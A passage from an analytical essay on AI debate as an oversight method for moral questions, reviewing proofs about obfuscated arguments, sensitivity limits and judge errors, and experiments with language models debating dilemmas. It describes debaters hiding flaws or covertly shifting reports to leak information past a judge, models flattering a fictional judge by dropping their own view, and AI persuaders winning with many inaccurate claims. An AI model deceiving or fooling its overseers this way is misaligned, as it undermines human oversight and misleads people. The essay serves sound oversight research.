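Adding the last two inequalities gives 0 < 0, which is impossible. The prior that the judge's formula adds to the total doesn't solve the problem. This is the two-feature case of the odd-or-even pattern that made verdicts swing in feature debate. If a moral question has this pattern, the judge can't treat the considerations as independent evidence.

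Keeling accepts that defenders of adding up reasons have reasonable answers to this case. They can say that we have described the reasons badly, because the only real reason to panic is that the bomb will go off. Or they can say that only our most basic reasons add up, and that a villain's success is not a basic reason. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, defends weighing reasons on a scale even though their weight depends on context. One way to do this is to use the context to set each reason's weight and then add up the weights.

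Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, describes a more general doubt about whether additivity is a substantive assumption. If only the value of the whole matters, we may always be able to divide it among the parts so that their values add up to it. Brown concludes that additivity is substantive only when the parts can exist by themselves, as the parts of a table can.

A debate judge hears the considerations one at a time and has to react to each before hearing the rest. Suppose Alice points out that an act gave pleasure to three people, and the judge gives each pleasure a strength of 2. Bob then reveals that they enjoyed watching someone's humiliation. A judge who treats this as one more consideration, with a strength of 0.3 against the act, is left at +5.7. A judge who sees that it changes the significance of the pleasures may decide that they count against the act, and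 could end up at −6 or lower. The interaction between the two considerations helps Bob refute Alice with a single statement, which is how debate is supposed to work. But the judge gets it wrong if Bob has no turn left, or if he doesn't explain the connection and the judge misses it.

Interaction can therefore help an honest debater quickly answer a long list of misleading considerations, or help a dishonest one dismiss good considerations as irrelevant to the case. To tell which is happening, the judge needs an intuition about how the considerations combine, and that intuition may also be mistaken.

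### True statements and right verdicts

Even a right verdict based on true statements may not be enough. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often choose among several winning arguments. In their example, a debater correctly proves that a bridge is unsafe, using evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a belief about the cause, which nobody was debating.

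Their appendix gives an example in which a program searches a list for any marked item, and one half of the list contains three times as many marked items as the other. The program always returns a correct answer, but three times out of four that answer comes from the half with more marked items. The answer is therefore also evidence of which half has more, which the program wasn't asked to find.

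Holland and colleagues study a debate in which one system reports a probability at each step of a long computation, and an opponent may challenge any report it thinks inaccurate. They prove that the first system can shift every report slightly, in a direction that depends on the answer to some side question, and still win about as often as if it had reported honestly. Each shift is too small for a challenge to succeed, but the information about the side question accumulates and can become substantial over a long debate. They also show that a judge can catch such shifts by checking whether the reports lean the same way over many steps, though this takes more work. The theorems cover only small shifts in numerical reports. The choice of which true evidence to present serves as motivation, and the theorems don't show that it leads to wrong verdicts.

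A moral debate may also change the judge's moral intuitions about other questions. Alice might rightly persuade a judge that it is permissible for a public agency to pay kidney donors, using examples that also make the judge more accepting of selling anything at all. If the same judge then decides other debates, Alice will have partly shaped the intuitions that serve as final premises there. A judge could check for this by rating a fixed set of unrelated cases before and after each debate.

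## Debate rules with proofs: close moral calls and inconsistent judges

In Kovařík and Carey's model, an honest debater can lose when the rules are simple. Other researchers have designed stricter rules and proved that honest debaters win under them. The proofs assume that the conclusion doesn't depend on too many delicate premises, and that a person who is asked about a final premise gives the right answer. Moral arguments may violate either assumption.

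### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described a problem that has shaped debate rules since. When people debated physics questions before human judges, a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that the opponent couldn't locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but only a few of the argument's many steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which.

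The simplest example is the question of whether RSA-2048, an enormous number from cryptography, has smaller factors. A fast test proves that it does without revealing them. A liar picks some number *X* and says that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but reliably telling which one would let an opponent find the factors, which nobody can do. The opponent can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. A liar can say the same about a long honest argument, so the judge can't easily tell the two situations apart.

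Alice's 13-round argument in population ethics resembles this. It uses 26 comparisons between populations, plus transitivity. A judge who is sure that the final population is worse must think that at least one of these 27 premises is false, but may not know which, because the comparisons all look alike. The probabilities the judge gives to each premise being false must sum to at least 1, but the judge can still be about 96% sure of each premise.

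Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust two kinds of argument. One is short enough for someone to search for flaws. The other is robust, meaning that if its conclusion is false, it must contain many flaws, and a random check would probably find one. They add that in their physics debates, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a final premise for the honest side to win. Few people are that confident about a moral intuition.

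### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring one debater, Alice, to write out reasoning that a person could verify step by step, however long it is. The other debater, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and a person judges that step. The method is meant for tasks such as drafting a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and nobody has time to check every sentence.

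The theory represents the person as a human-judgement oracle, which returns a person's answer to any single question. The debaters can usually predict these answers from what they have learned about people, so the real person answers only a few questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this number does not grow with the length of the reasoning. An honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

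They also allow for people whose answers vary at random. As Holland and colleagues restate it, the guarantee for this version covers only reasoning whose final answer changes little when the probabilities of the human answers change a little. So even the first of these protocols needed some limit on how sensitive an argument could be to such changes.

The main drawback of requiring proofs is their length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that when an AI system reaches an answer quickly through concepts that people don't have, a version that a person could check may be too long to write. A moral argument would have to answer every objection that Bob might raise. Debaters can avoid most of this work by splitting a claim into parts and examining only one of them, but then a dishonest debater can again hide a flaw among the parts.

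### Giving probabilities to the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) therefore has Bob estimate the probability that each part of Alice's claim is true, instead of saying which part is false. Alice then picks a part and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They split that part and repeat the process until they reach a question for the human judge. Alice is rewarded only if she named the right direction, and her reward depends on how far off Bob was.

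Suppose Alice has hidden one false part among ten, and neither debater knows where it is. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true part, where Bob's estimate is only 10 points off, so she gains little. If she does the same thing at the next level, his estimate will probably be only about one point off.

Bob can use the same low probabilities against an honest argument, so Alice's argument has to be stable, meaning that its conclusion doesn't change when a few of its premises are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number *ρ*. Suppose each answer to a part is wrong with probability at most *ε*. The argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*, however the errors are related.

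An honest Alice with a stable argument can win against any Bob. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice even if her argument is unstable. Instability makes the method less useful, because a true claim may fail, but not less safe, because a false claim still won't succeed. An earlier version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and corrected the mistake, and later joined as authors.

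### Splitting a claim and testing its sensitivity

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since found simpler rules. In Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the question into parts and answers each one. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand combines her answers, and she loses if the result differs from her answer to the whole question.
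3. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in the parts. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit *ρ*, Alice loses at once.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one part at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. This part becomes the new question, and Alice has to defend the answer she gave to it.
5. After an agreed number of levels, *d*, the human judge answers the last part. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

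Bob doesn't need to know which part is false. He only has to understand how the parts support the conclusion.

The measure of sensitivity, called fractional block sensitivity, comes from complexity theory. Call a set of parts critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. We give each critical set *B* a weight *w*(*B*) of zero or more, under the restriction that the sets containing any one part can't have a combined weight above 1. The sensitivity is the largest total weight we can give out:

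sensitivity = max Σ *w*(*B*), where for every part *i*, the sum of *w*(*B*) over the critical sets *B* that contain *i* is at most 1

Sensitivity is roughly the number of parts of an argument where a single error would overturn the conclusion. If a conclusion needs all *n* of its parts to be true, an error in any one is fatal, so the sensitivity is *n*. If it depends on only one part, the sensitivity is 1.

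Bob finds his strategy by solving a second problem. He gives each part *i* a weight *t*(*i*) of zero or more, making the total as small as possible while keeping the combined weight of every critical set at 1 or more. This smallest total equals the sensitivity. He then picks each part with a probability proportional to its weight.

If Alice's answer is false, the parts she got wrong form a critical set, because correcting them would reverse her conclusion. That set has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most *ρ*, so Bob picks one of its parts with probability at least 1/*ρ*. Alice must then defend another false answer at the next level, so after *d* levels she loses with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. An honest Alice always wins if she can find a split within the limit at every level and can answer every part. This guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is the best strategy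 for each debater whatever the other does. By contrast, prover-estimator debate stops a dishonest Alice only on average over many questions.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules could do much better. Suppose every split in the argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*. To tell a true conclusion from a false one 95% of the time, Bob and the judge together then need at least 0.9 × *ρ*ᵈ answers from the human-judgement oracle, counting the answers that Bob predicts. This holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument. It assumes that the final questions are all different and that we can learn about human judgement only by asking.

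The requirement can arise even without a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) proposes rules for a single system that has to prove its answer to a checker, and one of its methods needs a conclusion that survives errors in a small fraction of the human answers. Li and colleagues show that any such conclusion has low sensitivity.

### Ninety-nine considerations

Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with a claim that is true if most published papers support it. For a moral version, suppose paying kidney donors is right if at least 50 of 99 equally weighty considerations favour it.

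If 66 favour it, at least 17 of them must be false for the verdict to reverse. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so that any 17 have a combined weight of 1. The sensitivity is the total weight, 66/17, or about 4. If Alice is lying about the verdict, at least 17 of the 66 are false, so the chance that one picked at random is false is at least 17/66, or about 26%. If only 50 favour it, a single false one reverses the verdict, so Bob has to give each a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 50.

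The difference grows quickly if each consideration depends on 99 further ones, and each of those on 99 more. Three levels would then take about 4³ = 64 debates in the first case and 50³ = 125,000 in the second. Examining the whole argument would mean checking 970,299 final premises.

| Considerations in favour, out of 99 | Failures needed to reverse the verdict | Sensitivity | Sensitivity cubed (three levels) |
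|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 51 | 2 | 25.5 | about 16,600 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | about 770 |
| 65 | 16 | 4.06 | about 67 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | about 58 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | about 8 |

The number of debates needed is on the order of 64, but running 64 doesn't make the verdict certain. With a limit of 4, a false answer might lose only one debate in 64 on average. Bob would then have about a 63% chance of catching it at least once in 64 debates, and about a 95% chance in 192.

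### What happens to a close call

With a limit of 4, Alice can defend a verdict that 66 of the 99 considerations support. She loses with 65, even though the verdict is still true. Raising the limit to 10 would let her defend a verdict that 55 support, but three levels would take about 1,000 debates instead of 64.

Bob's verdict does no better in the close case. If the considerations favor payment by only 50 to 49, a debater who reported them honestly would lose whichever answer they defended. The rules then produce no verdict, much as when a judge accepts "we don't know yet".

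Honesty can also put a debater at a disadvantage in a single debate. Suppose that the 50 considerations go straight to the judge. If Alice reports them truthfully, she always loses. If she claims that 66 are in favour, she passes the sensitivity test, and Bob finds one of the 16 false ones only 24% of the time. A debater who argued for the wrong verdict and claimed that 66 considerations were against payment would be caught about as often, 26% of the time. The remedy is to repeat the debate and count a single loss as defeat. Alice's exaggeration would survive ten debates only about 6% of the time.

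Li and colleagues call the limit "a very natural restriction" for claims that involve fuzzy human judgements, because every human answer may be slightly off and we should distrust an argument that a single wrong answer could overturn. If a judge gets each of the 99 answers wrong 5% of the time, independently, errors will reverse a 50 to 49 balance about four times in ten, but practically never a balance of 66 to 33. So if Alice loses a debate over a close balance, her claim may still be true, but nobody should be confident of it based on this judge's answers.

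That is a good defence of the rule, but the rule often doesn't help with close moral questions, which are the ones people are most likely to want help with. It also treats similar moral claims very differently depending on their form. To defend an act as permissible against 99 possible objections, Alice has to claim that they all fail, which gives a sensitivity of 99, and she loses. A debater who says that the act is wrong needs only one sound objection, so that claim has a sensitivity of 1. The rules can therefore establish that an act is wrong but not, in this way, that it is permissible, even if every objection to it is bad.

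Alice may find a different split. She could group the objections into three kinds and claim that each kind fails. This has a sensitivity of 3, but each kind has to be split again at the next level. Or she could ask the judge whether the considerations in favour outweigh those against, which has a sensitivity of only 1 because everything depends on one answer. But then the judge has to weigh all 99 considerations unaided, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. A low sensitivity means that Bob knows where to look for an error, but an error may still be likely.

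The test also depends on the rule that combines the parts. A majority vote assumes that every consideration counts equally and that none changes the weight of another, which Kagan and others dispute. Li and colleagues allow any rule that people can easily verify, so the rule could include weights and interactions. But moral disputes are often about what those weights should be.

### Two good arguments for opposite answers

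The proof also assumes that each question has one right answer. If a question is split in an acceptable way and its parts are answered correctly, combining those answers must give the right answer to the whole question. A judge's conflicting intuitions can make this impossible.

Take the question of whether 100 million people at a welfare level of 3 would be better than 1 million at 100. An Alice who says yes can use Huemer's argument, which has three parts:

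- It would be better if the million rose to 101 and another 99 million people lived at 1.
- It would be better still if all 100 million lived at 3.
- "Better than" is transitive.

An Alice who says no can also use three parts:

- A population of very happy people is better than any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.
- Lives at 100 are very happy.
- Lives at 3 are barely worth living.

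Each conclusion follows if all of its parts are true, so each split has a sensitivity of 3, which is below the limit of 4. Suppose the judge accepts all six parts, as many people would if they considered them one at a time. Whichever answer Alice gives, Bob picks one of her parts, the judge agrees with her, and she wins. According to the theorem, Alice should lose at least one debate in three when her answer is false. Here she never loses, because the proof relies on her having answered some part wrongly, and this judge accepts every part.

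The proof is valid, but its assumptions are false for such a judge, so its guarantee doesn't apply to the debate. Repeating the debate doesn't help, because Alice would win every time. The defender always wins here, whatever the true answer is. Under the stricter rule considered for population ethics, where a debater loses if the opponent finds a conflicting intuition, the attacker always won, again regardless of the true answer.

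Forbidding one of the two splits would settle the moral question in advance, as would dropping an intuition before the debate. The rules could instead let Bob present the opposing argument, so that the judge notices the conflict and has to revise some intuition. However, the theorems assume that the human-judgement oracle gives fixed answers. A judge violates this assumption by answering differently after hearing the other side, or by rating the trolley switch differently depending on which case came first.

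Alice can be inconsistent too. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, point out that a debater might define a term differently in different parts of an argument. A judge who sees only one part wouldn't notice. Socrates' argument against Polus would pass easily, although it shifts between the onlooker's pain and the wrongdoer's. Buhl and colleagues say that prover-estimator debate doesn't catch this. Barnes and Christiano had proposed cross-examination, in which Bob can question a saved copy of Alice that doesn't know which part the debate went on to examine. He could ask the copy whose pain she meant. This would expose the ambiguity, but it wouldn't help with the judge who accepts all six claims about population, since no term changes meaning there.

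### Judges who are wrong in the same direction

Random mistakes by judges matter less than systematic ones, which lean the same way each time. In the example with 99 considerations, suppose that 20 of the 66 in favour are versions of one intuition. If that intuition is a prejudice, all 20 are wrong together, only 46 of the 99 are left in favour, and the true verdict is the opposite. The argument still passes the test, and Bob can't win by picking one of the 20, because the judge shares the prejudice. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that debate may not work for tasks without clear standards, on which human judgement is systematically flawed, because debate has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence. They also expect training to concentrate an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

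Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests a protocol for a judge who is wrong about some questions when nobody knows which. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of the questions of some kind. Bob may then rewrite the judge's answers to any set of these questions up to that fraction, however he likes. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any such rewriting. For example, if Bob could rewrite 10% of the 99 answers, he could change nine, so Alice would need at least 59 considerations in her favour instead of 50.

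The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. People might be right about 99% of the moral questions that come up in ordinary life, and trained debaters might still steer nearly every debate into the other 1%. Irving recognises this and distinguishes the questions people naturally face from those that debaters end up asking. We can observe the questions debaters ask, but it's less plausible that people are nearly always right about them, especially if they are as strange as the footbridge case.

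Wei Dai, commenting on the post, raised the opposite worry. If we count all questions, only a tiny fraction are relevant to any one dispute, so Bob could change every answer that matters. In a debate about meat, he might reject all of the judge's intuitions about animals without exceeding his allowance, and Alice would then lose regardless of the truth.

Dai also asked how anyone could measure *ε* without known right answers. Irving replied that in some cases we can get more accurate answers by paying for larger teams with more expertise and time. Otherwise, he suggested raising *ε* until the system stops being useful and then lowering it a little, which he admitted "isn't amazing". The first method works for moral questions only if more time and expertise bring people closer to the right answer, and in the trolley experiments neither reflection nor training in philosophy reduced the effect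 of order. The second method shows how large *ε* can be before the system stops being useful, but not how often people are wrong.

The 2025 safety case sketch, which Irving also co-wrote, outlines a structured argument that an AI agent can safely do research inside an AI company. Buhl and colleagues assume that the judges' systematic error stays within some bound and that a model trained to imitate the judges adds little error. They expect random errors to average out during training. To test the judges, they suggest running trial debates, comparing verdicts with known answers in mathematics and looking for known biases elsewhere. They concede that results from mathematics may not carry over and that people may have undiscovered biases. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to secure.

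Even the assumption about random errors needs care. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn what is true from a judge's verdicts. On some problems constructed in the paper, a learner with a perfect judge makes at most *d* mistakes, but *k* wrong verdicts can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, the learner's error rate approaches the rate of wrong labels. The paper lets an adversary choose which verdicts are wrong, so the result doesn't show that random errors do as much damage, but a judge's moral prejudice is more like the adversary's choice than like random noise.

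Buhl and colleagues limit their sketch to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude questions that involve value judgements, partly because they expect moral and emotional bias to be less common in AI research. Extending their argument to a system that answers moral questions would require the missing evidence that judges' moral errors are bounded.

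## An experiment: language models debating moral dilemmas

Theorems about debate cannot settle how language models behave when they argue about right and wrong before a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran several thousand such debates for *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* and concluded that the results support the refutation advantage. Their debaters did argue more persuasively for the side they favoured, but this could have happened even if no debater refuted the other's arguments.

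### What counts as a lie

Earlier tests of debate mostly used questions with known answers, and researchers treated the debater assigned the wrong answer as the liar. Carro and colleagues object that a liar must also believe the claim is false, so they count a debater as lying when it argues against its own belief, whether or not that belief is true. A debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer might argue for it as well as an honest opponent argues for the right one, without the supposed disadvantage of lying. Philosophers disagree about whether a lie must also be false, but this definition lets researchers test debate on moral questions, which have no answer key.

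If an experiment finds that debaters argue better for what they believe, this helps a judge find the truth only when their beliefs are true. A debater with a sincere but mistaken moral view would have the same advantage.

### How the debates worked

Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions. Two hundred came from MoralChoice, a set of scenarios with two possible actions, where the better action is sometimes obvious and sometimes not. Another 50 were moral dilemmas from MoCa, a dataset based on cognitive science papers. The last 50 were opinion questions from the BeRDS dataset, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

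The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered each question five times, and its most common answer counted as its belief. The researchers then reworded the questions and discarded every question on which any of the four models changed its answer, leaving 145 questions.

A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged all the debates, with instructions to be objective. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. The debates had two formats:

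- **Simultaneous.** Both debaters wrote at the same time and saw only the statements from earlier rounds. Each pair of models debated each question twice, swapping sides, and the judge read each debate in both orders. This gave 24 verdicts per question.
- **Sequential.** The second debater read the first one's statement before replying in the same round. This gave 12 verdicts per question.

For comparison, the researchers also ran consultancies, with a single adviser whom the judge could question. These gave eight verdicts per question.

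Before each sequential debate and each consultancy, one model chose which side to defend. The researchers first told it, falsely, that the judge was someone who would probably disagree with its belief. A model that had put duty above revenge, for example, might be told that the judge was vindictive and liked vigilante justice. The models often abandoned their own view to suit the fictional judge, but rarely did so when they had no description. If trained debaters behaved like this, both might open with whatever moral view they expected the judge to hold, and the judge would never hear the other side.

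### Belief, order and quality

Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A player with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. In simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of 111, Claude Sonnet 4 had 13, GPT-4o had −35 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had −88. The researchers also rated each model separately for debates in which it defended its belief and debates in which it argued against it, and all four had a higher rating when defending their belief. The judge also accepted a consultant's answer more often when the consultant believed it. However, the researchers tested the significance of rating differences only between models, not between the two ratings of a single model.

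In sequential debates, the second speaker had an advantage. Each pair of models had 290 of these debates, so an unbiased judge would have given the second speaker about 145 wins. For five of the six pairs, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. Kovařík and Carey suggest using this kind of difference as a warning sign.

Speaking last may not fully explain why the second speaker won more often. The first speaker chose its side, and the second speaker had to take the other. Since models often chose the side that suited the fictional judge, many first speakers were probably arguing against their own belief. The second speaker would then have had the side the models preferred, and if the real judge preferred it too, the second speaker would have won more often even without the last word. Carro and colleagues reversed who spoke first to rule out effects of assignment,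 but the new first speaker also chose its side. Assigning sides at random would remove this problem.

The judge was very consistent. Carro and colleagues counted how often it chose the same side of a question across debates with different debaters. The baseline for comparison is a judge that tosses a coin, which would score above 50% because one side usually gets more than half of a small number of tosses.

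| Format | Verdicts per question | Average share for the more common verdict | The same share for a judge who tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The judge scored 77.7% in consultancy. Half of the consultants argued for each side, so it would have scored exactly 50% if it had always believed the consultant. If the judge had a preferred answer to each question and always accepted advice that agreed with it, it must have rejected about 55% of the advice that disagreed. Carro and colleagues also suspect that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced its decisions.

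Finally, they had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief, without telling it which was which. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more mental effort in people and leads to more elaborate stories, though they are unsure whether this applies to AI systems.

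### Does this support the refutation advantage?

Carro and colleagues say that truth keeps its advantage, because the models were most persuasive when they were not lying. But they may have been persuasive because the judge already agreed with them. Developers train their models on similar text and with similar feedback, and Anthropic made both the judge and one of the debaters. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) shows how similar models' opinions can be. Seven of the eight models would divert the trolley in the standard case, and the other declined to choose. When pressed, all eight said that Heinz, who steals a drug to save his wife in a well-known dilemma, was justified. If the judge shared the debaters' opinions to this extent, a debater who defended its own belief was usually defending the judge's belief too.

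The argument ratings fit this explanation. The side whose arguments GPT-5-chat rated lower tended to win. If the believed side had won because its case was better, one might expect GPT-5-chat to have rated its arguments higher. This isn't conclusive, because GPT-5-chat rated individual arguments rather than whole debates, and a debater can win with one good reply to an opponent.

Many of the questions also have an easy side. In one, a personal trainer decides whether to claim certificates he doesn't have. In another, a shopper considers mocking the height of a stranger who can't reach the top shelf. Nearly any judge would vote against the mockery, and nearly any model would believe it is wrong, so the believed side would win even if belief had no effect on how well a model argues. Carro and colleagues had each debater argue both sides because some sides are easier to defend. This makes the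 comparison between models fair, but a model's believed side can still be the easier one.

The rule for discarding questions, which removed over half of the original 300, probably made this worse. Models are likely to change their answer to a reworded question when the choice is difficult, so discarding those questions would remove many of the hardest dilemmas.

The false descriptions of the judge may have widened the gap in sequential debates and consultancies. A model that has to defend revenge before a supposedly vindictive judge may appeal to the pleasure of getting even, which would be a poor argument to make to the real judge.

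Sincere debaters could still have a real advantage. Developers train these models to be honest, so the models may argue poorly for views they reject. But debate training rewards winning on any side, and Carro and colleagues note that people find deception easier with practice. This handicap could therefore shrink during training, which is when the method depends on it.

No human judged any of these debates. Carro and colleagues did use human judges in their 2026 experiment, but for factual claims about science and technology.

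### What models do with harder dilemmas

Models disagree much more about the dilemmas that divide people. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used the 1,000 posts that most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated these posts in pairs, choosing among five verdicts, including that the writer is to blame and that everyone is to blame. There was no separate judge, and a debate ended when the two models agreed or after four rounds.

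When the models wrote simultaneously, they agreed in the first round on between 53% and 66% of the dilemmas, depending on the pair. After four rounds they still disagreed on 9% to 17%. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on only 3.1% of the dilemmas when it debated Claude and 0.6% when it debated Gemini, while Claude changed 28.2% of its verdicts against GPT-4.1 and Gemini changed 41.2%. When the models spoke in turn, however, GPT-4.1 tended to agree with the verdicts it had just read, so its firmness in the simultaneous debates is weak evidence that its reasons were strong.

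Pairs that came to agree also cited more of the same values by the end. The overlap grew by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in debates that never reached agreement. The models may have persuaded each other, or one may have copied the other's reasons along with its verdict.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested what happens when moral argument becomes a training signal. They took 156 dilemmas from classic literature, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. For each dilemma, a small model from Google's Gemma family wrote eight competing arguments from the standpoint of each of five ethical theories. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and its preferences determined the reward. The reward therefore came from a model's verdict on moral arguments, as it would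 in debate training with a model judge, but this wasn't a debate because the arguments did not answer one another.

Training made the model more decisive. On ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas, the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. The model also wrote "must" and "should" much more often, which it had rewarded in its own judgements. But its moral judgement did not improve. It sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%), and its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. So a steady answer, which was used to identify a belief in the 2025 debates, may reflect a confident style more than a considered view.

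De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also compared the model's verdicts with human ratings of 15,000 pairs of arguments. They counted only the pairs on which the model chose the same argument regardless of the order in which the two were presented. Where people strongly preferred one argument, the model's choice matched theirs 93% of the time. Where people had little or no preference, it matched 55% of the time, and a much larger model's choice matched only 57% of the time. If a debate about a hard dilemma produces two arguments of similar quality, a model judge's choice may be barely better than chance at predicting which one people would find better.

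### An experiment that could separate the explanations

In the 2025 debates, the side a debater believed, the side the judge favored and the side that was easier to argue were probably the same most of the time. A better experiment would include cases where these sides differ.

1. **Measure the judge's opinions.** Before any debate, the researchers ask each judge every question. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) describes a suitable method for models, using 78 moral dilemmas. The researchers record how likely a model is to choose each point on a seven-point scale between two options, then show it a persuasive argument and see how the probabilities change. A simple version would be cheap for the 2025 debates too. Asking Claude 3.5 Haiku the 145 questions five times each would take only 725 short answers.
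2. **Use only hard dilemmas.** The questions should divide people, as the Reddit posts did. The two debaters should also have steady but opposite beliefs about each question, so that each side has one debater who believes it and one who doesn't.
3. **Include judges who disagree with the debaters.** Rahman and colleagues recruited people with opposing views for their COVID-19 debates, and researchers could do the same for moral questions. The judges should not know what the debaters believe. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the ideal judge as one who has no prior leaning and doesn't know which side the model favours. Few people have no leaning on moral questions, so the practical alternative is to recruit equal numbers on each side.
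4. **Have every debater defend both sides before every kind of judge.** The researchers assign the sides and the speaking order at random.

The possible explanations then predict different results.

| Explanation | When the judge disagrees with the debater's belief | When a believer and a non-believer defend the same side before the same judge |
|---|---|---|
| The judge shares the debaters' opinions | The debater does worse on the side it believes | Both do equally well |
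| Some questions have an easy side | The easy side wins, whoever believes it | Both do equally well |
| Debaters argue better for what they believe | The debater does better than the judge's opinion would predict | The believer does better |

The last column is the most useful because it holds the question, the side and the judge fixed. The believer might also win because it is the stronger debater, as o3 usually was. Correcting for this requires enough questions on which the weaker model is the believer.

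If debaters arguing for what they believed did win more often, even with judges who disagreed with them, Carro and colleagues would be right that lying is harder in their sense. That would give truth an advantage only if models' moral beliefs were right more often than wrong, which this experiment does not measure.

### Much stronger debaters

The models in the 2025 debates were much weaker than today's, and stronger ones may sway a judge more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuader. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, AI systems moved them about 14 points further, and elite competitive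 debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points further. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

The fourth study involved a moral choice with real money. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

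Hackenburg and colleagues trace the advantage mostly to volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to about the length and speed of human debaters, they made about 12 claims and were no more persuasive than the debaters, who by then had received about eight hours of coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners' suspicions that their partner had made things up were almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate.

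None of these persuaders faced an opponent, so the study doesn't show what would happen in a debate. Two equally strong systems would have the same speed and word limit, and each could point out the other's false claims. Listeners seldom noticed false claims unaided, which is a good reason to have an opponent. But corrections must also fit within the word limit, and they work only on claims that contain a factual error. If Bob floods a debate with misleading moral intuitions, Alice has no factual error to correct, and answering each intuition usually takes longer than stating it.

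Stronger debaters might also make the judge's first opinion matter less. In the 2025 debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku nearly always favoured the same side of a question, whoever argued for it. If people judging much stronger debaters changed their minds as readily as Hackenburg's participants did, the verdict would depend more on the debate. That would help honest debaters correct a judge's prejudice, but also help dishonest ones talk a judge out of a sound intuition.

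The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, about ten months after most of the policy conversations, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. About four and a half months after the donation study, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving. People may have forgotten good reasons or recovered from bad ones, and the figures don't show which. In AI debate, however, the judge's verdict becomes the reward right after the debate, when the effect is strongest. If the right answer is what the judge would accept after reflection, researchers should also ask some judges for their verdict weeks later to see whether the same side still wins.

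*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites some direct evidence about widening the gap between debaters and judges, though not on moral questions. The evidence comes from a comparison of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.
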